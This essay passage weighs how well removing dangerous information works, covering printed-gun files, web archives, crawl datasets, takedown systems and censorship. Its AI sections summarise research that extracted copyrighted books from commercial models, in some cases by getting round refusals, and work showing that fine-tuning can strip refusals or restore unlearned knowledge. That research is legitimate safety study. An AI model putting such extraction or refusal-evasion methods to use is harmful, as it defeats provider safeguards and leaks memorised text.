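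Screening on sites where hobbyists share designs avoids some of this, because a person can review a doubtful upload before anyone prints it. In 2025 a large site agreed to screen uploads for gun parts automatically after Manhattan's district attorney complained. This may keep such designs away from people looking for a toy or a shelf bracket. Sites that exist to share gun designs will not screen them out voluntarily. In February 2026 California and San Francisco sued one such site, which they say offers code for more than 150 guns and accessories. A federal court in Florida refused its operators' request to block the suit as an attack on "purely Floridian speech".

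In October, San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes plastic for 3D printers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026), the county alleges that Polymaker made a "strategic business choice" to market plastic for illegal guns. The county needs an allegation of this kind because the same plastic is also used to make ordinary objects such as flowerpots.

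### Kits

American police call a gun without a serial number a ghost gun, because they cannot trace it to a buyer. Many come from kits, which require no printer or file and contain most of a gun's parts, including an unfinished frame that the buyer completes at home.

A 2022 federal rule requires companies that sell gun kits to put serial numbers on them and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in March 2025, reasoning that a kit can count as a gun just as a flat-packed table counts as a table. Justice Neil Gorsuch added a limit: "Few would call a pile of unfinished logs a table." That limit matters to anyone who hopes to regulate the raw plastic used in 3D printing in the same way.

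The Court had not considered whether the rule violated the right to bear arms. In August 2026 a Texas judge decided that it did, but he blocked it only for some of Defense Distributed's products and for the Second Amendment Foundation's members, according to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026). The next month a federal judge ruled against Delaware's ban on unfinished frames, and the state has asked her to reconsider, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling*. Governments that restrict parts instead of files therefore face disputes about the right to bear arms rather than free speech, and they may lose those too.

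### Did the recall fail?

The recall of the Liberator files failed within days, if recall means that people who want the files can no longer get them. Copies have stayed online since, and Defense Distributed again offers files to Americans who pass its screening.

The designs have also improved since the Liberator, which fired one shot. In 2019 other designers formed an online group that released a semi-automatic carbine needing no regulated gun parts. The State Department's demand had stopped one publisher from sharing his files, but designers elsewhere could work without his files or permission.

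This does not show how much harm the files did. In 2017 police reported to federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes. By 2023 the annual figure was nearly 27,500, but, according to Fortune, the federal report does not give the number made on printers. In California, officers now recover about 11,000 ghost guns and homemade conversion devices a year, up from roughly two dozen a decade ago. Officials there say kit guns are far more common than guns made from scratch on a printer.

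The timing cannot separate the two causes either. Polymer80, a Nevada company whose kits often turned up in crimes, started in May 2013, the same month Wilson released the Liberator, so a rise in ghost guns after that date fits either explanation. Some of the increase may also reflect police officers learning to recognise and report such guns. Privately made guns remain a small share of the several hundred thousand guns that police submit for tracing each year.

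3D printers can produce conversion devices, which are illegal parts that make a factory-made semi-automatic pistol fire continuously. *3D Printed Weapons Keep Showing Up in Crime* reports that production of these devices has risen sharply, largely because of printers. A count of printed guns would miss them, although they may be among the more dangerous results of sharing files.

Individual cases show that printed guns are a real danger. Police say that the gun that killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York in December 2024 was probably printed. In the spring of 2026, San Diego police took printed guns and parts from the home of a 16-year-old whom the Los Angeles Times describes as a would-be school shooter. A 16-year-old cannot buy a pistol in a shop, so the files may have given him a gun he would otherwise have struggled to get. The files add much less for an adult with a clean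 record in a state with many gun shops.

How much the files matter also depends on what else is for sale. Suppose 100 people in a state want an untraceable gun, and 80 would buy a kit, 15 would buy an ordinary gun illegally and five would print one. If every gun file vanished, only those five would be affected, and some of them would buy a kit instead. If the kits vanished and half of the 80 turned to printing, 45 people would depend on the files. The files will therefore probably matter more in states that succeed in restricting kits. Polymer80, a kit maker, closed in July 2024 because of its legal costs, but no national count of printed guns exists to show whether its customers turned to printing.

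### Futility and delay

Gun-file publishers argue that a ban is useless and unconstitutional. They say the people most determined to get the files can still find copies, while the law threatens hobbyists, designers and publishers who want to discuss them. They also object to letting New Jersey prosecute someone in Texas for running a website there. They see a file as information, like a printed blueprint, and think the government should punish the person who misuses a gun.

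The first half of this argument holds only if everyone who might misuse a gun file is determined. The states reply that many are not. An angry teenager may give up if the files are missing from the sites he knows, or if a friend warns him that sending them is a crime. This extra effort or delay is called friction. It can work even while some copies remain available, so the survival of the Liberator files does not refute the states' reply. Legal risk also discourages reputable sites and companies from distributing the files, and these are easier for beginners to use than a file-sharing network.

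There is good evidence that the law changed what publishers do. Under threat from New Jersey, Defense Distributed first replaced instant downloads with files sent by post, and later began refusing the state's unlicensed residents. There is no comparable evidence about how many people then gave up. A useful study would compare the number of printed guns recovered in New Jersey and in similar states before and after 2018, but police would have had to record which guns were printed.

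In the New Jersey case, the plaintiffs also claimed that the law violated the right to make guns. The court rejected this claim because they had not named anyone who had tried to print a gun and been unable to. This is weak evidence that people who wanted the files could still get them. Perhaps none of the foundation's members had wanted to print a gun, or a member who had tried may not have wanted to tell a court about it.

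## Web archives, crawl datasets and AI models as lasting copies

People chose to keep the Liberator files, but automatic programs copy web pages without anyone deciding that a particular page is worth keeping. Suppose the retired professor in the earlier example realises that his technical document could help a poisoner, and his university deletes it. By then the Internet Archive may have saved the page, a crawl dataset (a stored collection of web pages copied in bulk by an automatic program) may contain it, and a company may have trained an AI model on that dataset, all outside the university's control.

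### The Wayback Machine

The Internet Archive's programs follow links, save the pages they find and date each copy. Anyone can also ask the Wayback Machine to save a page immediately. If a page is later taken down, a visitor can enter its address, choose a saved copy by date and read the page as it was then.

The Internet Archive's web collection passed one trillion pages in October 2025, 29 years after it began (*One Trillion Web Pages Archived*, 2025). The Archive now captures 800 million pages a day, according to Jonah Edwards (2026), who manages its infrastructure. At that rate, the next trillion would take about three and a half years. A data centre in Vancouver mirrors material from the main site in California, and the Archive is adding sites in Europe and the Caribbean.

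These mirrors protect the collection against a fire or a hostile government in one country, but they do not make the professor's task much harder, because one organisation controls them all. A site's owner can ask the Archive to exclude a page, and if it agrees, visitors see a notice instead of the saved copies. The professor would have to ask every other web archive separately.

For years the Archive also hid old copies of any site whose current owner used a robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay away. A new owner of a web address could therefore hide pages that somebody else had written. The Archive began to ignore the file on American government sites in 2016, and the next year it announced plans to do so more widely.

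An archive can hide a saved page without deleting it. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that the *Guardian* lets the Archive's crawler in but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages. The Archive can therefore hold articles that ordinary readers cannot easily open. Hiding a page would stop someone casually looking for the professor's recipe, but the copy can reappear if the Archive changes its rules or somebody breaks into its computers.

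### Publishers that block the Archive

Many publishers try to keep their pages out of the Internet Archive. According to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, the *New York Times* imposed what the Wayback Machine's director called a "hard block" in late 2025. Reddit had announced its own block that year. WIRED reported in April 2026 that 23 major news sites were blocking a crawler commonly used for the project. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* gives a wider count of 241 news sites, many of them owned by the publisher of *USA Today*. By June, more than 340 local American news sites were limiting the Archive's access, according to TagTeam's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

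The publishers fear that the Internet Archive gives AI companies a way round publishers' defences, and several are suing AI companies for training models on their articles. They have some reason to worry, since The Next Web cites a 2023 analysis that found the Archive's data in major training datasets. Techdirt objects that the publishers are giving up the historical record over something that might happen. The Archive says that it limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for automated copying.

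Blocking the Archive stops new captures but leaves old ones in place. If blocking spreads, fewer future pages will have archived copies, so deleting a page will be more effective, even when someone has a bad reason to delete it. EFF (2026) points out that archived copies are often the only reliable record of how a news story first appeared.

Governments also delete information they have published. On 31 January 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, took down pages and data to comply with a presidential order about gender. In February a judge ordered the agency to restore them. By then, archivists had been saving government sites for months. The End of Term Archive, a joint project that includes the Internet Archive, captures these sites before and after a presidential election, and again after the inauguration. The Wayback Machine's director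 admits that the project always misses some material, however much it plans.

An archive is of little use for holding officials to account if they can have it edited on request. A health ministry that could have any page removed by calling it dangerous could also remove its own embarrassing statistics. An archive can reduce this risk by requiring reasons, having its own staff judge them and keeping a public record of what it withdrew. However, that record would give readers clues about the withdrawn material, as a redaction does.

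### Common Crawl

Common Crawl, the non-profit whose archive Pew used to study lost pages, regularly copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download them. It stores the pages in large files, so the professor's document would be among thousands of unrelated pages. It also publishes an index of where each page is. Companies and researchers download the files in bulk, filter them and build training datasets from what is left. According to Press Gazette, the *New York Times* claims in its lawsuit against OpenAI that Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training mix for GPT-3.

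Common Crawl says it obeys robots.txt and complies with removal requests made in good faith. It also says its files are "immutable", so it cannot edit them after publication. Leaving the files unchanged is a choice, since any organisation can delete or replace its files. But removing one page would mean rewriting a whole file and correcting the index, and repeated crawls may have put the same page in dozens of files.

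In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl did not appear to be deleting material that publishers had asked it to remove. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers, had made its request in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that "approximately 50%" of the material was gone, according to PPC Land, and other publishers heard that the work was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. Reisner checked when each stored file had last changed and found no sign that the content files had been modified since 2016. He also found many articles by the publishers that had complained.

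Common Crawl denied lying and said, in a statement quoted by PPC Land, that nobody had ever claimed the work was "instantaneous or complete". That does not explain the file dates, because removing even half of the Danish articles should have changed or replaced some files. However, Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports that Common Crawl complied when BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy group, asked it to remove two million news articles. Inspecting the files again would show whether the articles were removed from them or only from the index.

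Publishers who do not want Common Crawl to copy their sites can also join a public register. Search Engine Journal reports that the register includes the BBC and the Associated Press. According to MediaPost, an American publishers' association complained that joining prevents future copying but does not remove pages already stored. Lawyers for another publishers' group are examining whether Common Crawl's assurances were misleading enough to sue over.

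Even if Common Crawl deleted a document completely, copies that others had already downloaded would remain. Some of these copies are easier to search than the original dataset. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To* (2026), a study of what models memorise, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech indexed three public training corpora so that a program could find documents containing a given string of words. The index of the largest corpus takes up 52 terabytes, which a university can store easily. If such a corpus included the professor's document, a researcher who remembered one unusual sentence from it could recover the text.

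### Withdrawn datasets

The German non-profit LAION used Common Crawl's pages to build LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image addresses with captions. Companies used it to train image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset within days. Child-protection organisations helped it identify the links, and it issued a cleaned version in August 2024.

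The cleaned list raised the same problem as the two editions of Smyth's history, because anyone who had kept the old list could compare it with the new one. LAION said that the two differed by tens of millions of entries, nearly all of them harmless, so the comparison would not single out the illegal images. LAION could therefore encourage people with the old list to delete everything missing from the new one. But the reissue relied on their cooperation, and it could not change models that companies had already trained on the original.

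Withdrawing a dataset without a clear explanation may achieve even less. Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of pictures of people. Their creators had withdrawn two of the collections in 2019 after criticism over privacy. These were Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, with about ten million photographs of public figures and others, and Duke University's footage of people walking across its campus. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan reported in 2021 that both were still available as copies or as parts of other datasets, and that researchers were still publishing work based on them. Those researchers might have stopped if journals had refused their papers, but refusals would not deter someone who wanted a dangerous dataset for a harmful purpose and had no need to publish.

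### What a model memorises

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and one page usually changes them only slightly. Sometimes, however, training stores a passage so specifically that the model can reproduce it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use "memorisation" for storing the passage and "extraction" for reproducing it. A successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a failed one proves little, because another prompt might have worked.

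In the standard test, researchers give a model 50 tokens from a document and see whether it continues with the next 50. A model rarely succeeds by luck. Even if it gave each correct token a 90% chance, it would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%). Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it exactly, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

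Researchers tested 14 models on up to 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Most models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the whole collection, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It had memorised under 0.4% of a less famous novel, Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the model's training and could extract only its copyright notice and some well-known quotations.

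Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated, such as famous books, which are quoted all over the web. A model would probably not retain the professor's document word for word, because it sat at only one address. Earlier estimates put the share of training sequences that models memorise at between 0.1% and 10%, but an average is of little use for judging one document.

A model can also learn a document's content without storing its words. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it reproduced none of the book closely enough to count as extraction. It still wrote a scene in which the right character faced the right monsters. A copyright test would score this as zero, but a poisoner could use a method described in different words. Exact wording matters much less for an idea hazard than for a data hazard such as a genetic sequence.

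### Books from commercial models

GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* comes from *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which tested four online commercial models whose providers try to stop them from reciting copyrighted text. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book.

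| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the main run | Did the researchers have to get round a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

Each figure comes from a single run with its own settings, so the table does not rank the models by risk. Most of the other runs on books in copyright recovered 10% or less. As expected, the runs recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, because all four models had finished training by then.

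People who are not trying to extract training text see much less of it. Barmina and colleagues prompted three fully open models with ordinary sentences, and at most 3 in 10,000 replies were passages of 50 tokens or more copied whole from the training corpus. A deliberate attack, using prompts taken from training documents, produced between 14 and 52 in 10,000. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as they did under the attack, but most of that was software licences, code and templates, which appear many times on the web.

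### Unlearning

If a company learns that its model has memorised the professor's document, the surest remedy is to train a new model without it, which costs about as much as training the first one. An alternative is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. For example, a developer can briefly train the model to give the unwanted answers a low probability, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities.

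A small change to a model can stop it from giving an answer without removing the information the answer depends on, just as removing a book's card from a library catalogue makes the book hard to find but leaves it on the shelf. The model would pass a test that only asks about the subject whether the information had been removed or only made harder to retrieve.

Stricter tests of unlearning try to bring the knowledge back. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts the models had supposedly unlearned. The models then recovered others that they could not have guessed from the ones they were given. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before the unlearning, so most of the information must have remained in the weights.

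The same thing seems to happen with text that a model has been trained not to recite. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) commercial models on novels by Haruki Murakami, then asked them to write passages based on summaries of other authors' books. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories, which the models would not have seen in their original training, had little effect. This suggests that fine-tuning on the novels allowed the models to recover text they had already stored.

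The 85–90% figure is probably much too high. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), by one of the researchers behind the earlier book studies, objects that the figure counts matches of only five words, while the usual minimum is about 37. A phrase like "Two cups on the table" could appear in any novel. The summaries may also have leaked phrases from the books into the prompts. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that a capable model will copy text from its prompt whether or not it was trained on that text, so researchers need to run the same test on comparable text the model was not trained on.

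Liu and colleagues' own figures allow a rough correction. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, their measure covered 49% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of that came from runs of more than 50 words, or a little under 3% of a typical book. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* the figure was 69%. Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine, so fine-tuning does bring back some stored text, but far less than the headline suggests.

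More training on other subjects doesn't reliably erase old text from a model. Barmina and colleagues compared a model with a version trained on a further 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them from a Danish collection. The extra training only modestly reduced long word-for-word copying from the original corpus.

### Filtering before training

A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by removing dangerous documents from the corpus before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this for biology by filtering material related to biological threats out of the text and training models from scratch on the rest. The models knew little about the filtered subjects and did about as well as others on unrelated tests. They were also much more resistant to later fine-tuning on the missing material than models whose safeguards had been added after training, because they had no hidden knowledge for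 the fine-tuning to bring back.

Developers who filter training data have to decide what is dangerous before they pay for training, and they cannot use filtering to repair an existing model. A crude filter may remove papers that doctors need along with those that would help an attacker, which makes the model less useful in medicine. A finer filter takes more work and still misses some documents, and these may include dangerous ones written in euphemisms.

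Filtering also leaves the documents online. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them. If the Wayback Machine still has the professor's page, an AI agent that can search the web may find it, and a filtered model can help its user follow it. Filtering protects best when a model has no search tool and its user does not know what to look for.

### Open weights and the LLaMA leak

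A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once. If the company releases the model's weights publicly, anyone can download the model and run it without the company's permission or knowledge. Each downloaded copy contains everything the model has memorised.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan to a peer-to-peer download of all the weights. Meta sent takedown notices to sites such as GitHub, but people who already had the files kept sharing them. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops. The leak mattered much less after that July, when Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

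The leaked files also contained parts of books. Cooper and colleagues later tested LLaMA's largest version and found that about a quarter of the first Harry Potter book was in passages that it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing. They note that a court could treat a model as an illegal copy of what it has memorised and order its destruction, as courts have done with pirated DVDs. Such an order would work against a company that keeps its weights private, but it could not reach the people who downloaded LLaMA, because Meta does not know who they are.

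Releasing a model's weights also undermines refusal training and unlearning. Someone with the files can fine-tune away the refusals or try to recover the unlearned material, and can keep trying for months without anyone noticing. Filtering the training data is more robust because it doesn't depend on controlling the model after release, although someone with enough suitable text can teach a filtered model what it lacks.

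### An unreliable copy

A model is a poor place to look for one lost document. An archive returns the page as it stood on a certain date, while a model's output may come from that page, come from other pages or be made up, with no indication of which. Ahmed and colleagues could measure how much of Harry Potter they had recovered only because they had the full text to compare it with. A poisoner could not check a model's output this way without already having the original, which would make the model unnecessary.

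Small errors in a model's recall matter when every detail has to be right. If a model recalls each letter of a 1,000-letter genetic sequence correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance that it gets the whole sequence right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the user could not tell which attempts had succeeded without checking them against another source. Errors in a general method are less of an obstacle to a skilled chemist, who may notice and correct them. The chemist can also ask the model follow-up questions, which is not possible with an archived page.

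A provider can make a hosted model even less useful as a copy. GPT-4.1 refused to go past the end of the first chapter of Harry Potter, although it sometimes continued when the researchers retried later. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their method in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By the end of November, Anthropic's app no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the researchers do not claim that their report was the reason. After the 90 days, the method still worked on some of the systems.

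If the professor's method turned up in a hosted model's answers, the company could block those answers the same day and leave the method out of its next training corpus. If the model were open, the company could correct only the next release, and people who preferred the old one could keep using it.

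## What takedown systems can and cannot do

Most web pages are harder to withdraw than an answer from a hosted AI model. Someone who wants a page gone has to persuade a host, a search engine or an internet provider to act, and each controls only part of the route between the page and its readers.

### What each system reaches

The copyright notice, which makes a host delete a copy at a particular address, is one of six systems in wide use.

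| System | Who starts it | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | The owner of a work | Removes a copy or a link | Copies elsewhere, and the ideas in the work |
| EU delisting | The person a page is about | Removes a link from searches for that person's name | The page, and other searches that find it |
| Hash matching | A platform's own software | Blocks or flags copies of known files | New files, heavily altered copies, and services that do not check |
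| EU one-hour rule | A national authority | Makes a host remove terrorist material | Copies on hosts that ignore EU law |
| US Take It Down Act | The person in an intimate image | Makes a platform remove it and known identical copies | Altered copies, and copies on other platforms |
| Site blocking | Usually a court | Stops internet providers from connecting customers to a site | The site itself |

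In 2014 Mario Costeja González won the European right to delisting, which lets a person ask a search engine to stop showing a page in searches for their name. The company weighs the person's privacy against the public's interest in the page, and if it refuses, the person can complain to a regulator or a court. In 2019 Europe's highest court held that Google need not delist pages from its sites outside the EU. The right helps people whose neighbours or employers look them up, but it is little use against a recipe for poison, because people search for that by the name of the poison.

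Hash matching starts with a list of files that somebody has already judged illegal or dangerous. A service computes a fingerprint of each new upload and compares it with the fingerprints on the list, so it does not need the banned files. An ordinary fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. Services often use perceptual hashes instead, which record features such as the pattern of light and dark, so that a resized picture still gets a similar fingerprint. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, works this way, and platforms use it to find images of child sexual abuse. Each service has to decide how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match, because a strict setting lets more altered copies through and a lenient one blocks more innocent pictures.

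Matching also works only on content the service can see. A platform cannot check end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, unless software on the user's device does the checking. In 2021 Apple announced software that would check photos on iPhones before they went to its servers. It dropped the plan the next year, after critics warned that governments could demand that Apple add other material to the list.

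Since June 2022, national authorities in the EU have been able to order a host to remove terrorist material within one hour. A host that keeps failing to comply risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The law exempts material that people publish for journalism, research, art or education. The hour starts when the host receives the order, so the rule doesn't limit how long material stays online before an official notices it.

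The American Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-made fakes. Its rules for platforms came into force on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces them. A platform must remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, and may have to pay $53,088 for each violation (FTC, 2026). According to the law firm summary *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (Orrick, 2026), the Act broadly covers websites, apps and services that provide a forum for users' own material. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to complain about a platform that misses the deadline. The rules are less than five months old, so it is too early to judge their effect.

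### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Rosen (2019), a Facebook vice president, reported in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live and about 4,000 in total before Facebook removed it. Nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook took the video down within minutes of hearing from the police, which would have met a one-hour deadline. By then a user of 8chan, a forum popular with extremists, had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

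In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they appeared. Of the copies Facebook found, its software therefore stopped about 80% before anyone could watch them there. The true share was lower, because the total leaves out copies that Facebook never found. Rosen gives no viewing figures for the 300,000 that got through. If each had only ten views, they would have had 3 million in total, 750 times as many as the original.

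Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch video. Some people edited it deliberately to defeat the matching, but many others made it harder to recognise by accident, such as by filming a television with a phone. Facebook began comparing soundtracks as well as pictures, and *Update on New Zealand* (2019) reports that it shared the versions with other companies through a joint database. Rosen contrasts the video with official propaganda from groups such as ISIS, which the same technology had handled well. That propaganda circulated among a small core of supporters, and the mainstream media did not rebroadcast it. He also thought that news reports about the video may have prompted people to look for it and share it.

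### Blocking pirate sites

Site blocking leaves the material online, and customers can get around it with a VPN or a mirror site, but it can still change what people do. In 2012, British courts ordered six internet providers, which together had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. They ordered blocks on 19 more sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all, since the blocks applied to everyone but affected only those who used the sites.

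| Sites blocked | Visits to other piracy sites | VPN use | Visits to paid legal streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | Rose | Rose | No lasting change |
| 19 (2013) | Fell for sites that store films, but not for peer-to-peer sites | Rose | +8% |
| 53 (2014) | Fell | No clear change | +7% to +12% |

After the block on The Pirate Bay, people went to other piracy sites they already knew. When many sites disappeared at once, fewer people knew a replacement they could trust, and searching for one took time and risked infecting their computers. Danaher and colleagues also considered whether the larger blocks had frightened people by making the authorities look serious. Fear should have reduced visits to peer-to-peer sites too, but in 2013 it did not, so they think inconvenience is the more likely explanation.

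After the 2014 blocks, an affected user made only roughly one extra visit to a legal site every four to six months. An earlier report, *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), found that visits to the 53 blocked sites fell by 90%. According to Michael Smith, one of Danaher's co-authors, piracy of all kinds fell by only 22% among affected users, so most of it continued elsewhere. Even 22% may be too high because, according to the 2020 article, its method probably overstates the fall in visits to unblocked sites. The researchers' centre receives money from the American film industry, although they say the industry had no control over the work. They followed each block for only three months, and people may have found new sites later.

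Danaher and colleagues compare these results with studies of sites that shut down completely. Megaupload stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, and its closure raised sales of the biggest films. The German site Kino.to only linked to films stored elsewhere. When it closed, several new sites replaced it, and legal viewing did not rise. Closing the host therefore seems to achieve more than closing one route to it, but the host may be in a country that will not cooperate.

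### Why inconvenience works

Margaret Roberts, the political scientist who studied China's sudden block on Instagram, divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding in her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017). Fear, the threat of punishment, is aimed mainly at journalists, activists and people with large followings. Flooding drowns out unwelcome news with distracting posts, and she estimates that government workers write about 448 million of them a year. Most people mainly encounter friction, which she compares to a tax because they can usually get the information if they spend time or money on it.

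Few people make the effort to get round internet blocks. Surveys found that only 3–5% of urban residents in China used a VPN. Judging by users' locations, Twitter had about as many regular users in mainland China, where it was blocked, as in Hong Kong, where it was not, although the mainland's online population was around 100 times larger. Among people surveyed who knew how the block worked but did not get round it, many said that they had no reason to, did not know how or found it too much bother, and very few said they were afraid.

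Making information harder to reach fails when people suddenly want it badly. Many more people in China turned to VPNs in the days after the 2015 explosion at the port of Tianjin, as they had when China blocked Instagram.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to tools for reaching blocked sites and recorded which foreign sites they visited. A 2018 draft of the article gives a sample of 1,800 students, while Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports about 1,400, two-thirds of whom received the tools. Nearly half of the students with free access never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked news sites.

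For the first four months, the researchers also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news, first with newsletters about foreign media and then with quizzes for small cash prizes. These students went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading blocked sites after the prizes stopped. They also trusted foreign news more, and about 23% paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had not wanted the news because they underestimated its value.

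A file that hardly anyone looks for is protected partly by people's indifference, and a warning that the file is important may remove that protection, just as the newsletters overcame students' indifference to foreign news. The comparison is loose, because the researchers paid students to read, and foreign news interests more people than a technical method for doing harm.

### Ten thousand readers or one attacker

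Suppose removal cuts the number of people who get some material from 10,000 to 500. If the harm is proportional to that number, it falls by 95%. This is roughly true of film piracy and of much of the distress people suffer when their intimate pictures circulate. Now suppose the material is a method for making a weapon, and one of the 10,000 is determined to use it and has a 20% chance of success. He will probably still find it, and if he does, the chance of an attack is still 20%.

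The outcome depends on whom the inconvenience turns away. Suppose ten of the 10,000 readers would use the method, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 40%. If removal turned people away at random, each of the ten would have a one-in-20 chance of still getting the method, and the chance of a successful attack would fall to about 2.5%. If eight of the ten persisted and got the method, it would fall only to 34%. The number of readers drops by 95% in both cases, so that drop does not measure how much the risk has fallen.

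Roberts's evidence gives some reason to expect that takedowns will be least effective against the most capable people. Chinese people who evade the censors are younger, richer and better educated than those who do not, and more interested in the blocked material. In the Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, she says friction lets people get what they really want while discouraging most others. The people who could do most with a dangerous biological method are also likely to know how to find a removed file. Friction should do more against an impulsive person with little skill, such as an angry teenager looking for gun files. Its usefulness therefore depends on who could carry out the harm.

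Propaganda usually needs an audience, so disrupting it can achieve a lot even if some copies survive. Maura Conway and colleagues followed jihadist accounts on Twitter in early 2017 and found that the platform was closing accounts that supported the Islamic State much faster than those of other jihadists, which left Islamic State supporters little time to gather followers. Many of these supporters had moved to Telegram, a messaging app. In November 2019 Europol, the EU's police agency, worked with Telegram to remove many of the group's channels within days, and supporters scattered to smaller apps. Someone who has to rebuild a channel every week reaches fewer recruits, but takedowns do little to stop a plotter who already belongs to a private group.

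The Christchurch video could do both kinds of harm, distressing each additional viewer and inspiring a single imitator. In May 2022 a gunman who murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, wrote that a clip of the Christchurch attack had helped to radicalize him. He broadcast his own attack on Twitch, which cut him off within two minutes of the first shots. A copy on another site had more than 3 million views before it was removed.

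### Futility, friction and free speech

The argument that removal is futile is strongest when a single determined attacker could do the harm. Its proponents can add that people make new copies while hosts delete old ones, that publicity may bring new readers, and that people who learn to get around one block can get around others. The argument is weaker for harm that grows with the audience. Visits to 53 blocked pirate sites fell by 90%, even though anyone could have downloaded a VPN.

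Supporters of friction accept that some people will get through, but compare friction to a bicycle lock, which is worth having although thieves can cut it. The studies from Britain and China support them on ordinary behaviour but did not measure attacks. Nobody has shown that making a dangerous technical document harder to find lowers the chance that somebody uses it, and such an effect would be very hard to measure because there are so few attackers.

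The best evidence that friction works also supports critics' strongest objection to it, which is that people may not notice it. Roberts found that only half of the internet users in one urban survey knew about the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign sites. People are often angry when they notice censorship, but they may mistake a missing page for a technical fault. A democratic government that adopted the same methods could remove embarrassing material along with dangerous material, and few people would notice.

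Takedown systems also make mistakes. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample from more than 100 million copyright requests, most of them sent automatically to Google's search engine. They reported in 2016 that about one request in 25 named a page that plainly did not contain the work in question, and that nearly 30% were questionable in some way. At that rate, 100 million requests would include 4 million clear mistakes. The Anthropic notice that disabled some 8,000 unrelated projects was unusual mainly because so many people noticed it. In 2017 YouTube's automatic system removed thousands of videos that documented the war in Syria, some of which investigators wanted as evidence of war crimes. Facebook banned the Christchurch video even in news reports and in posts that condemned the attack.

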